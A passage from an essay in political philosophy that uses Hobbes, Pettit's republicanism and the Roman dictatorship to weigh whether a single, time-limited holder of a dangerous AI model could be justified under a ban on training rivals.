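Hobbes's idea of freedom also makes the ban look less restrictive. On Pettit's reading, Hobbes thought a choice was unfree only if something stopped people from doing what they wanted, so the ban would take no freedom from a country that never wanted to train a model. Pettit endorses Isaiah Berlin's objection that, on this view, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. A country could likewise free itself from dependence, on Hobbes's view, just by ceasing to mind it.

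But even Hobbes thought that subjects had to obey a ruler only as long as the ruler could protect them. If criminals were attacking a country's hospitals and the holder would not help repair the hospitals' software, that country would have no Hobbesian reason to respect the ban. Security can therefore justify a sole holder only if outsiders get security too. The holder could provide it by making the repairs on its own initiative, without giving anyone a right to demand them.

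A republican would not accept that, because the hospitals would still depend on the holder's goodwill. Pettit distinguishes the possibility that somebody will gain power over us, which should worry us in proportion to its probability, from power that somebody already has, which is objectionable even if its holder will almost certainly never use it. A republican might therefore accept some extra risk of theft to have several holders instead of one unaccountable holder. That risk would have to be limited, because a thief with the model could dominate people too.

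The Romans could appoint a dictator with sweeping powers to deal with a particular crisis, traditionally for no more than six months. The office became a threat to the republic when Sulla held it without a time limit and Caesar took it for life. Under the older Roman pattern, a sole holder of dangerous AI would have a defined task, such as repairing the world's most important software before attackers obtained similar models, and would lose its exclusive right on a date it could not change.
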